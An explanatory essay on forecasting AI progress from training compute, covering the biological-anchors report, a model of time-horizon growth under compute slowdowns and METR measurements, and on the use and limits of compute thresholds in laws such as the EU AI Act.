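Many forecasts of AI treat training compute as the main driver of progress. The best-known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it might take to train an AI that would transform the economy. The estimates ranged from about 10^24 FLOP, for the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, to about 10^41, for the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when somebody could afford each amount, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. Such forecasts assume that developers will keep raising their budgets, so they depend on continued demand for larger systems.

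Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if budgets grew more slowly. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments that themselves need compute, and it follows that

Growth rate of time horizon ∝ growth rate of research compute

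If compute growth halved, the time horizon of AI agents would double every 14 months instead of every seven. OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. On that path, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly as a power law, with some levelling off at the top. The researchers don't consider this decisive because of the levelling off and because they tested only two families.

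Agents have since moved ahead of the forecast. METR measured them at 27 hours, which is 2.6 doublings short of a working month of about 167 hours. They would reach a month in mid-2028 at seven months per doubling, or at the end of 2029 at 14 months. The comparison is rough because METR used a newer and harder set of tasks for the 27-hour measurement.

The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own improvement without more compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that such progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain is now 9% and rising. So for now, a compute slowdown would probably slow progress at the frontier.

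A forecaster could instead predict automation task by task, by listing the tasks in a job, estimating how well each must be done, and estimating when a system that meets that standard will cost less than a person. Suppose existing systems could do 40% of an office's work well enough, but are cheaper than staff for only 10%. If frontier progress stopped tomorrow, falling costs could still raise the automated share from 10% to 40% over the following years, but no further. A forecast based only on frontier compute would miss that rise, and one based only on costs would not show that it stops at 40%.

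### Laws that count operations

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the size of a training run can serve as a proxy for risk. Developers also know this size before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

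Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The smallest Llama 2 model took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/119 of the EU's limit. At those rates, a developer could use that amount of compute to match a model trained at the EU's limit after 14 to 52 months.

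Regulators can lower the compute threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below it. But a lower threshold would cover many more developers and more harmless systems. The weather model GraphCast took up to 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so a rule based only on compute might eventually have to treat a weather model like a dangerous general model. A compute threshold can also miss powerful systems. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the old American threshold would not have covered them.

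Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning longer at run time. Barnett warns that developers could evade a limit on large computing clusters by splitting one training run across many small clusters.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of stopping dangerous AI development. The proposed system would ban training runs above a threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett focuses on training models because it is easier to control than running them. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments also could not be sure that a rival had deleted every copy of a trained model. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if algorithms improved until one consumer graphics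 card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the compute threshold. Regulators who want to monitor the leading developers can raise it as those developers use more compute, and Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in those developers' models. A rule meant to prevent access to a particular capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, has to stop everyone who can develop a model with that capability, and their number grows every year. For that purpose, a compute threshold mainly provides time to prepare defences.
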